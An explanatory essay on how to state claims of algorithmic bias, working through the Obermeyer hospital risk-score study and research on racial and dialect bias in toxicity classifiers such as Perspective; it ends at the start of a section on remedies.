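These frameworks can help build a complete claim of bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum's origins and Suresh and Guttag's stages help identify the mechanism, and Shelby and colleagues' list helps name the harm. Ekstrand and colleagues' questions help identify the affected group and choose a fair comparison. The claim also needs a precise description of the system's behaviour and the moral standard it breaks. Finally, it needs a statement of what evidence would refute it, so that the system's owner can answer the claim and the critic can find out if it is mistaken.

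All seven parts are available for a commercial program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a 2019 paper in *Science*. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care-management program with additional nurses and appointments, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

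Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. The Black patients also had worse results on tests for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

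This happened because the program's designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They generally do, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance from a clinic and distrust of doctors can keep people from getting care, and doctors may also treat Black patients differently. The program therefore underestimated the needs of patients who got less care than they needed.

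| Part of the claim | The hospital algorithm |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The program gives Black patients the same score as healthier white patients |
| Affected group | Black patients who are ill enough for the extra care but score below the cut-off |
| Harm | They miss additional nursing and appointments, which is an allocative harm |
| Mechanism | The program uses cost to stand for medical need, and hospitals spend less on Black patients who are equally ill |
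| Moral standard | People with equal medical need should have an equal chance of extra care |
| Comparison | The health of Black and white patients who have the same score |
| Refuting evidence | Patients with the same score prove to be equally ill, whatever their race |

The refuting evidence in the table would disprove the whole claim, but other findings could disprove only the proposed mechanism. For instance, if hospitals had spent equally on equally ill patients, the gap in health would still have been real, but it would have had a different cause and needed a different remedy.

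Knowing the mechanism ruled out several popular remedies. Deleting race from the data was impossible because the program did not use race. More records of Black patients would not have helped, since each new record would have used the same stand-in for need. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the problem was in t (how the label was measured), not s (how the data were sampled). An ordinary accuracy check would also have missed the problem, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

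Obermeyer and colleagues' remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. They trained three versions of their own on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the version predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. A new version that predicted health as well as cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

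An insurer might object to the moral standard on the grounds that if the programme is meant to save money, cost is the right thing to predict and the original program did its job. The version that predicted avoidable costs partly answers this objection. Extra care can prevent an emergency visit but can't do much about other expenses, so even an insurer who cared only about money would have a reason to switch to that version. The switch would bring in more Black patients, but not as many as a version based on illness, so the disagreement about purpose still matters.

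The new target is also imperfect because, as Suresh and Guttag point out, a diagnosis is only a proxy for having a condition, and doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. Black patients who seldom see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses than illnesses, so the true gap may be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and a program that counts diagnoses may still underestimate some patients' needs. Improving the software also does not make access to care more equal.

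### How practitioners manage without a definition

People who build commercial systems often have less to work with than Obermeyer and colleagues, who had time, data and a programme with a clear purpose. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025).

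The participants found it hard to define fairness. They distinguished the fairness that rules or regulations require from other kinds. US law, for example, forbids racial discrimination in recommending jobs but not in recommending dates, so an engineer who moves from one product to the other cannot tell whether the same test should apply. The law does not cover whether a video service should help little-known creators. Even where the law did set a goal, participants had no standard method for reaching it. One said that each part of the system needed a different kind of "debiasing", and others had thousands of user groups to compare.

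The participants mostly relied on experience. They began with measures from earlier projects, which one participant called "intuition-based", and had written more than five new ones by the end of a typical project. Old measures were hard to reuse because the records contained the code but no explanation of what it was for. No participant spent more than a tenth of their working time on fairness.

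Participants found their companies' legal teams much easier to work with than the fairness teams. Lawyers joined at the start and, when they refused something, explained why and what the risks were. Fairness teams usually arrived after a system already had users, and sometimes commented on outdated designs. One participant recalled being warned by a fairness team that part of a model might introduce bias, and wanting to know why. Stating the mechanism and the expected harm in the warning would have explained the team's reasoning.

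Yan and colleagues interviewed few people, recruited some through their own contacts and included no one from a fairness team, so the comparison covers only one side. Lawyers also have an easier task because legislators and courts have already settled what counts as discrimination in hiring, whereas a fairness team has to argue for a standard before applying one. A written form would make that argument easier to follow, but someone would still need the time and authority to make it.

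In the dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) draws on five studies with more than 100 users, item providers, practitioners and fairness experts to argue that no measure can fully capture fairness. Smith uses the term "pragmatic fairness" for how teams working under business constraints arrive at an evaluation that is imperfect but satisfactory. This is a sensible view of what a company can do in a few hours a week, but an outsider still needs to know whom the evaluation satisfies. If a team records which harm it measured, for which group and by what standard, other people can judge whether the result is good enough or just convenient for the team.

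### Harms that nobody foresaw

Developers often can't know what harm a system will do, which is one objection to demanding precise claims. Yan and colleagues' participants looked for problems before release, but one said it was "not rare" to find another bias afterwards. Recommenders are especially hard to test in advance because their effects depend on people's responses, which then become new training data. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022), which adapts methods from information security to the prevention of harm, explicitly assumes that a harm "can be identified".

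The hospital algorithm supports this objection. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap when hospitals were already using the program, and they needed scores, costs, diagnoses and race for the same patients to find it. The patients did not have these data. If a hospital had refused to hear complaints until someone could explain the mechanism, no patient could have complained.

People should be able to raise a concern without stating all seven parts. A patient who says "I am as ill as the man in the next bed, and only he was offered a nurse" has described a behaviour and a harm, which is enough to justify an investigation. The other parts become necessary when someone claims to have found or removed a bias. Security engineers already work this way. They cannot list every flaw in a program before release, but when they find one, they describe it in enough detail for a colleague to reproduce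 it and check the fix.

Developers can also write down harms that they only suspect. Ekstrand and colleagues, for example, suggest that a doctor who searches for research on a condition might receive only studies whose participants did not resemble the patient, though nobody has yet documented this harm. A researcher could test this without waiting for a patient to be injured, by comparing the participants in the studies that a search engine ranks highly with the people who have the condition. If they match, the suspicion was wrong, at least for that condition.

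### Harms that a definition leaves out

Another objection is that once a company has precisely defined the harm it will measure, it may ignore others. In ECHO, for example, Tantalaki and colleagues removed social-system harms from the students' list because such harms are diffuse and hard to trace to particular development decisions. The results therefore contain no predictions about entrenched inequality or environmental damage, and a developer who used them as a checklist would not be reminded of either.

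Michael Madaio and others have proposed "positive ambiguity", which means deliberately leaving checklists and similar documents partly unspecified so that teams can adapt them. Yan and colleagues, who cite the proposal, add that nobody has established how vague such a document can become before it stops standardising anything.

Much of this objection is about closed lists of harms. A claim that Black patients miss extra care does not imply that the program does no other harm. A harm can also fit more than one category. Ekstrand and colleagues describe their categories as overlapping, and give the example of a catalogue that fails to label a children's book as one. The catalogue misrepresents the book, and the book's author loses readers who would have found it. The danger is that a company will pass one test and announce that its system is "unbiased". It could instead make the narrower claim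 that Black and white patients with the same score are now equally ill, which leaves other questions open.

Even with a precise definition of harm, an engineer with a few hours a week for fairness will probably spend them on the harm that is already measured and put off harms that are difficult to count. A vague definition would not prevent this either, but a precise one at least lets readers see what it leaves out. For example, readers who know that the hospital claim compares patients with the same score can see that it does not cover people without insurance, who never received a score.

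## Toxicity detection: when African American English is scored as offensive

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the hospital program's scores against blood tests, but researchers who study toxicity detection have no such test, because whether a post is offensive depends partly on who wrote it and who reads it. Two papers reported racial bias in software that detects abusive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) mainly compared how often classifiers wrongly called tweets offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared how often classifiers flagged tweets at all, rightly or wrongly. Both found that these rates were usually higher for tweets in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Many but not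 all Black Americans use AAE, and so do some other people.

### How a toxicity classifier works

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post is to be offensive. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, cites a definition of toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that might make someone leave a discussion. Developers build a classifier in four steps, and dialect can affect the result at each one.

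Developers of toxicity detectors start by collecting posts. Because abuse is rare (Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1% to 3% of tweets), they search for words that often appear in it. If speakers of one dialect use those words in friendly conversation, the search also collects many of their harmless posts. This affected a dataset that Davidson and others published in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech, and collected too much African American English (AAE) because some terms common in AAE appeared more often than the other terms.

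Next, people label the posts, usually crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online and see only the text, without the author or the conversation. A worker who doesn't know AAE may mistake a greeting between friends for an insult. Nearly half of the workers who labelled another large collection, published by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others in 2018, were in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues object that the collection's makers did not consider whether this affected the labels. Workers' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

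In training, the software then learns which words and phrases best predict the labels. It has no record of the workers' reasons, so a spelling common in posts they called offensive will raise the score of later posts that contain it.

Finally, whoever uses the classifier chooses a threshold, the score above which a post is hidden or sent to a moderator. Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, a widely used tool from a company owned by Google's parent. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day.) Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 95%. Any threshold between those scores would flag only the second sentence.

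Changing the threshold affects how many posts a platform flags, but it may not remove the gap between dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the public classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes.

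### Estimating a tweet's dialect

Twitter profiles rarely state the user's race, and tweets carry no label for dialect, so both 2019 teams relied on an estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers built it from 59.2 million location-tagged tweets sent in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and then averaged these figures for each user.

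A statistical model then worked out which words went with which of four census groups: white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. It assigned every word in a tweet to one group, and repeated the assignment until the results settled. The probability of choosing group k for a word was proportional to

P(word | k) × (nₖ + απₖ)

Here P(word | k) is how common the word is in the group's language, nₖ is the number of other words in the tweet already assigned to the group, and πₖ is the group's average share of the population where the user tweets. The constant α, which the researchers set at 10, sets how much weight the neighbourhood's demographics get. Because the model also uses the words in each tweet, it can find AAE in one tweet and standard English in another by the same person.

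To check the model, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor looked for features of AAE that linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned language as in the rest. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. The method therefore finds AAE, but it does so by comparing vocabularies, and the researchers called the census figures only a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics.

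### Sap and colleagues' labels and errors

Sap and colleagues studied the 2017 and 2018 collections. Workers had labeled each of the 24,783 tweets in the first as "hate speech", "offensive" or neither, and each of the roughly 100,000 in the second as "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. Sap and colleagues calculated the correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, between each label and the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the second. For "hate speech" in the first collection, it was −0.06.

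Almost all of these correlations persisted when Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing any one word. The exception was the "hateful" label in the second collection, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a". Many Black speakers use that form among themselves without hostility.

The keyword search may have gathered AAE tweets that really were offensive, so a correlation of 0.42 does not show that workers misjudged AAE. The way researchers collect tweets seems to matter, since Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections but at only 0.06 in a random sample of ordinary tweets. This comparison is rough, because AAE makes up a small part of ordinary tweets, which alone would lower the correlation.

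Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. These are the results for the 2017 collection:

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| False positive rate for "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| False positive rate for neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

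The classifier was more accurate on AAE, even though it wrongly called almost half of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive. This was possible because very few AAE tweets were non-offensive. The number of tweets with each label can be estimated from the table, because every wrong answer is a false positive for the label the classifier chose. Out of every 1,000 AAE tweets, workers had labelled about 916 offensive and about 84 something else. The classifier wrongly called 39 of those 84 offensive and made about 18 other mistakes, which leaves 943 correct answers. A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would have been right about 916 times, with a false positive rate of 100%.

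High accuracy on AAE therefore doesn't help someone whose harmless tweet is removed. The 46.3% figure is less precise than it looks, because it can rest on at most a few hundred of the roughly 3,700 tweets in the test set.

The false positive rate for "hate speech" went the other way and was nearly five times as high for white-aligned tweets. If a platform suspended people for hate speech and ignored posts that were merely offensive, white-aligned users would have more reason to complain about this classifier, although workers had labelled some of those false positives offensive. On a platform that hides offensive posts, AAE users would be much worse off. The classifier trained on the 2018 collection had almost the same accuracy for both groups (81.4% for AAE and 82.7% for white-aligned tweets), but its false positive rates were higher for AAE on both "abusive" (26.0% against 4.5%) and "hateful"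 (1.7% against 0.8%). A researcher who reported only accuracy would have found a bias against white-aligned tweets in one collection and almost none in the other.

Measuring only false positives, and not the abuse a system misses, can also mislead auditors. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can then look like the most fairly treated one.

All of these figures depend on the workers' labels being correct, which Sap and colleagues doubted. Suppose 100 of the 916 tweets that workers labeled offensive were in fact harmless. The classifier called nearly all of the 916 offensive, so its real false positive rate would be about 137 in 184, or 74%. Its accuracy on AAE tweets would fall to about 85%, below its accuracy on white-aligned tweets.

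### Telling workers whose English they are reading

Sap and colleagues tested whether workers misread AAE by asking new workers to judge 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. They answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether it could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally.

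Sap and colleagues scored these answers as 0, 0.5 and 1. For AAE tweets, the average score for offending anyone was 0.55 among workers who saw only the text and 0.44 in each of the groups that also saw the dialect or the author's race. The share who answered "yes" was 42.5% with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. Workers were less likely to be offended themselves when they saw the author's race (0.25, compared with 0.33 for the text alone), but seeing the dialect made no significant difference to this answer.

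The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what workers know, and it gives a mechanism for part of the gap. But it does not show whether workers changed their labels because they knew the dialect or because they were following instructions. Workers who saw the dialect or race also read that certain words "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them, and the instructions for race included worked examples. Sap and colleagues add that about three quarters of the workers were white and that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the 46.3% would disappear.

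It also leaves open which labels are right. People who think a dialect's speakers are the best judges of its insults will prefer the labels from workers who knew the dialect. Others will prefer the original labels because they consider a post offensive whenever it might offend an ordinary reader, and they can point out that moderated forums have such readers too.

### Davidson and colleagues' rates of flagging

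Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. For the third, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither in 2016. For the fourth, Waseem then had feminist and anti-racist activists relabel some of those tweets and label new ones. For the fifth, Jennifer Golbeck and others labelled tweets as harassment or not in 2017.

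Davidson and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for abuse. They used 1.1 million tweets from people whose language was at least 80% Black-aligned on average, and 14.5 million from people whose language was white-aligned to the same degree. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that each classifier flagged. The ratios in the table come from their unrounded figures.

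| Training collection | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
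| Founta and others | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Davidson and colleagues made eleven comparisons. Black-aligned tweets had a higher rate in nine, and the rates did not differ significantly in one. White-aligned tweets had a higher rate only for racism in Waseem and Hovy's collection. This was the one result that matched the researchers' expectation that white-aligned tweets would contain more racism, since white people often direct it at Black people. It is weak support, because the classifier hardly ever predicted racism for either group. They suspect this is because most of the racist tweets in its training data were about Muslims.

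The classifier trained on labels from Waseem's activists, who were supposed to be experts, still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Annotators chosen for their politics may not know the dialect.

A classifier can flag one group's tweets more often than another's without producing more false positives for that group. Suppose it flags 10 of every 100 tweets from one group and 5 of every 100 from another. If those are exactly the abusive tweets, it has made no mistakes. But it could flag tweets at the same rates if only 5 of every 100 in each group were abusive, and then at least 5 of the 10 flagged tweets from the first group would be harmless.

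The choice of measure makes a large difference to the size of the reported bias. For the label "offensive", Sap and colleagues found a false positive rate about 5 times as high for AAE as for white-aligned tweets, while Davidson and colleagues' classifier flagged AAE tweets 2.7 times as often. Both classifiers were trained on the same 2017 collection. When Sap and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled tweets, it gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English, a ratio of 2.1. Each figure is a measure of "racial bias" in the same data, but the ratios measure different things and are not directly comparable. The classifiers and test tweets also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

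### How much of the gap comes from swearing

Davidson and colleagues' second test checked whether a few frequent words caused the gap. The n-word with a final "a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. For each word, they compared only the tweets that contained it. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 collection predicted hate speech for 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta collection was still 2.7 times as likely to label Black-aligned tweets "hateful" as white-aligned ones.

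The 2017 classifier labelled nearly every tweet containing the n-word as hateful or offensive, whoever wrote it, so people who use the word more often have more of their tweets flagged. These two words explain only part of the gap. The classifier flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hate speech or offensive, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for about 3.3 of those points.

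Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English (AAE) tweets with milder words. The share that a classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. Four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be", made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the test and broadly confirmed that swearing mattered, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

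Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that expressions from a dictionary of AAE tended to raise toxicity scores, even after they left out all sentences with swear words. In one example, Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. These results are compatible with Harris and colleagues' finding, because swear words can raise the scores of the tweets that contain them while other AAE words and spellings raise the scores of the rest.

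The moral argument depends partly on what causes the gap. Where the cause is swearing, a forum that bans swearing could answer that it applies one rule to everybody, and a critic would have to argue that the rule is unfair to people who swear in a friendly way. The part of the gap caused by spelling is simpler to argue against, because no forum has a rule against spelling "forget" as it sounds. It may also be easier to fix, since Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, substantially reduced false positives by training a classifier to disregard signs of AAE.

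### Whether tweets are equally toxic in every dialect

Researchers who treat a gap in flagging as bias have to assume something about how toxic the tweets really are. Sap and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the average tweet "is not inherently more toxic in a particular dialect". They add that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. They calculate false positive rates from labeled tweets, so those rates depend on the labels being right rather than on this assumption.

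Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the two groups of tweets really differ in how much abuse they contain. They also point out a risk of circularity, because the dialect estimator identifies AAE by its words and the abuse classifiers may have learned to penalise some of those same words. Tweets with those words would then be more likely both to enter the Black-aligned group and to be flagged.

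Harris and colleagues suggest that most of the flagged tweets are harmless, because their tweets came from a moderated platform and were still online years later, so few were likely to be hate speech. This is plausible for hate speech but less so for rudeness, which Twitter mostly allowed. Ghimire assumed that none of the 20,000 tweets in the benchmark was toxic, and so counts every flag as a false positive. Ghimire lists this assumption as a limitation, but the study's graph still presents the results as false positive rates.

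Whether the assumption is true depends on the definition of toxicity. If a toxic tweet is one that contains a swear word, researchers can count the words, and the two that Davidson and colleagues counted are more common in Black-aligned tweets. If a toxic tweet is one that would make someone leave a discussion, researchers have to decide whose departure counts. A joke between two friends who speak AAE may make a stranger leave but not either friend. The assumption is more convincing as a moral position than as an estimate of how people behave. The moral position is that no dialect should count as ruder than another merely because outsiders find it ruder.

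Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking speakers of the dialect. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the output of eight systems, including GPT-4o and several programs built for moderation, with human judgements of 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the community concerned had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the 100 posts with the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best, for the language model Llama 3, was 0.04. One moderation program, WildGuard, flagged every post in which the annotators thought the author had reclaimed a slur.

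These results are stronger evidence of error than a gap in flagging rates, because the labels came from people who knew the language. But they apply to difficult posts and can't show whether ordinary tweets are equally toxic in every dialect. GPT-4o and the other language models in the study are also well behind the best current ones, which may do better. A direct test would need a random sample of posts by people who say they use AAE, labeled by other AAE speakers, and a similar sample for other dialects. Harris and colleagues called for such a collection in 2022.

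### Dialect as a stand-in for race

Most of the evidence for "racial bias" is about the dialect people write in rather than their race. Sap and colleagues also had a second set of tweets, from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. In these tweets, estimated AAE was only weakly correlated with having a Black author (0.21). The 2017 classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was Black, compared with about twice as likely if the tweet was in AAE. The survey data are the best evidence in either study for a claim about race, but they included only 374 Black participants and were still used to measure how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly.

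The dialect measure leaves out some Black users and includes some people who are not Black. Davidson and colleagues may have missed people who switch between AAE and standard English, because they kept only users who wrote mainly in one or the other. Harris and colleagues worry that the data also includes non-Black users who imitate AAE, often incorrectly.

As with the customer-support queue, whom to study depends on the reason for objecting. A critic who thinks no variety of English should be penalised would count every wrongly flagged author, Black or white. A critic who objects to how institutions have treated Black people's speech would focus on Black users and ask whether some now avoid AAE to keep their posts up. A count of flagged tweets would miss those users, because the tweets they write in standard English pass the filter.

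## Toxicity detection: speakers, people mentioned and people attacked

The dialect experiments of 2019 studied people whose harmless posts are removed because of the dialect they write in. Toxicity classifiers can also harm the people a post mentions and the people a racist post attacks, and researchers have called all of these failures racial bias. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field and sorts biases partly by the target of the harm, such as a race or a gender. Its categories identify the group harmed, but not whether its members are harmed as writers, as people mentioned or as people attacked. Changing a classifier to help people in one of these positions can hurt people in another.

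### Who loses what

A toxicity classifier can harm speakers when it mistakes a dialect or friendly banter for abuse and a platform removes the post. This is an allocative harm because the platform withholds a chance to take part. It is wrong if people with equally harmless things to say deserve the same chance to say them. The harm is not limited to speakers of African American English (AAE). Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly as practice in coping with real ones.

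A toxicity classifier can harm the people a post mentions by reacting to a single word. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and others at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic because they named an identity. Abusive comments mention some groups so often that a classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Dixon's team rebalanced the training data to weaken this link and used artificial sentences to test for it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that few companies publish failures like this.

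Ghimire gives a more recent example from the public classifier toxic-bert. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second. Whoever wrote the flagged post would lose it, whatever their religion. Muslims also suffer a representational harm, because the classifier rates a sentence as more toxic when it names their religion. The moral objection is that belonging to a group is not an offence. The claim that naming Muslims raises the score is easier to test than a claim about dialect, since a researcher can change one word and leave the rest of the sentence alone. If the scores stayed the same across many such pairs, the claim would be wrong.

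A classifier harms people under attack when it misses the abuse. It can miss racist posts that contain no slur or swear word, such as a sentence from a test collection that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. It can also miss abuse because its training data is too narrow. According to the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, one person wrote 90% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection, so a classifier trained on it learns mostly how that person writes. Targets of missed abuse may feel unsafe and leave, losing the same opportunity as a wrongly silenced speaker.

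In the worst cases, people may also face violence. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's algorithms amplified posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its moderation failed to respond properly to those posts.

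The moral argument is that a platform that bans racist abuse has a duty to protect everyone the ban covers. Someone who thinks even hateful speech should be allowed could agree that the abuse hurts and still deny that the platform is wrong to leave it up.

People who want a ban can also disagree about what equal protection means. If fairness means applying one standard to every individual, a platform should treat an insult to white people exactly like an insult to Black people, and missing either is equally a failure. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found an insult to white people that annotators had labelled harmless. A critic who starts from social hierarchies would answer that the same words do more damage to a group that already faces discrimination, and would want the platform to look for attacks on that group first.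 The first view calls for comparing the share of attacks on each race that the platform misses, while the second calls for giving more weight to missed attacks on groups that already face discrimination. A report of "racial bias" in moderation is ambiguous unless it specifies which standard it uses.

### A threshold that helps speakers and hurts targets

Suppose a forum removes every post that its classifier scores above a threshold. To check the results, moderators read a sample of 350 posts and work out which of them the forum would have removed at two thresholds. The numbers are invented.

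| Posts in the sample | Total | Removed at 0.5 | Removed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts in AAE | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| Harmless posts in other English that mention Black people | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Racist attacks on Black people | 50 | 40 | 25 |

Raising the threshold cuts the false positive rate from 30% to 10% for posts in AAE and from 20% to 10% for posts that mention Black people, but the share of attacks that stay up rises from 20% to 50%. A researcher would therefore report that racial bias had fallen by two thirds if they measured it by wrongly removed AAE posts, but that it had more than doubled if they measured it by missed attacks.

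The forum can't choose a threshold just by counting posts. The higher threshold restores 50 harmless posts and leaves up 15 more attacks, but hundreds of people may read one attack. However, readers can report an attack that stays up, while only the author may know that a harmless post was removed. The same Black user may also get her own posts back and see more abuse aimed at her.

The forum could raise the threshold only for posts in AAE. This would help AAE speakers, and attacks written in other kinds of English would still face the lower, stricter threshold. But the forum would have to guess each post's dialect, and any attack it mistook for AAE would get the higher threshold. The change would also not help people who write about Black people in standard English.

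### How annotators' beliefs affect both errors

A classifier's threshold matters less if the classifier separates abuse from harmless posts well, which depends on the labels it learned from. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how people's beliefs affect the labels they give. They used "bias" both for rating AAE as more toxic than it is and for rating anti-Black posts as less toxic than they are, but they explained this in a footnote and measured the two separately.

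In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained ordinary swearing. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities.

People who scored higher on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). For the AAE posts, the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. Racist beliefs also did not significantly predict how offensive people found the AAE posts. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that prejudiced annotators miss abuse than that they wrongly flag speech, though other researchers cite it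 as evidence of both.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, and six people rated each post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAE offensive fell just short of statistical significance. Conservatives also gave much higher racism ratings to AAE posts containing the n-word with a final "a". Sap and colleagues suggest that some people see any mention of race as racist, which would explain the high racism ratings for posts that attacked nobody.

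In the first study, White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to stop over-flagging. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who speak or understand AAE, or telling annotators about the dialect, which lowered offensiveness ratings in the 2019 experiment. Garg and colleagues warn that background information about authors can also trigger annotators' prejudices.

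People who strongly supported the freedom to say offensive things rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. This is a little surprising, because someone can consider a post racist and still think a platform should allow it. The usual labelling task doesn't separate these questions. A platform could ask annotators whether a post attacks someone, and decide for itself which attacks to remove.

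Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with participants' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was not quite significant, and they called this comparison a pilot. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores did not match either group's ratings well.

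### Three remedies and what each counted as bias

In 2020 and 2021, several teams tried to repair classifiers that over-flagged AAE. They shared an aim but disagreed about what the fault was.

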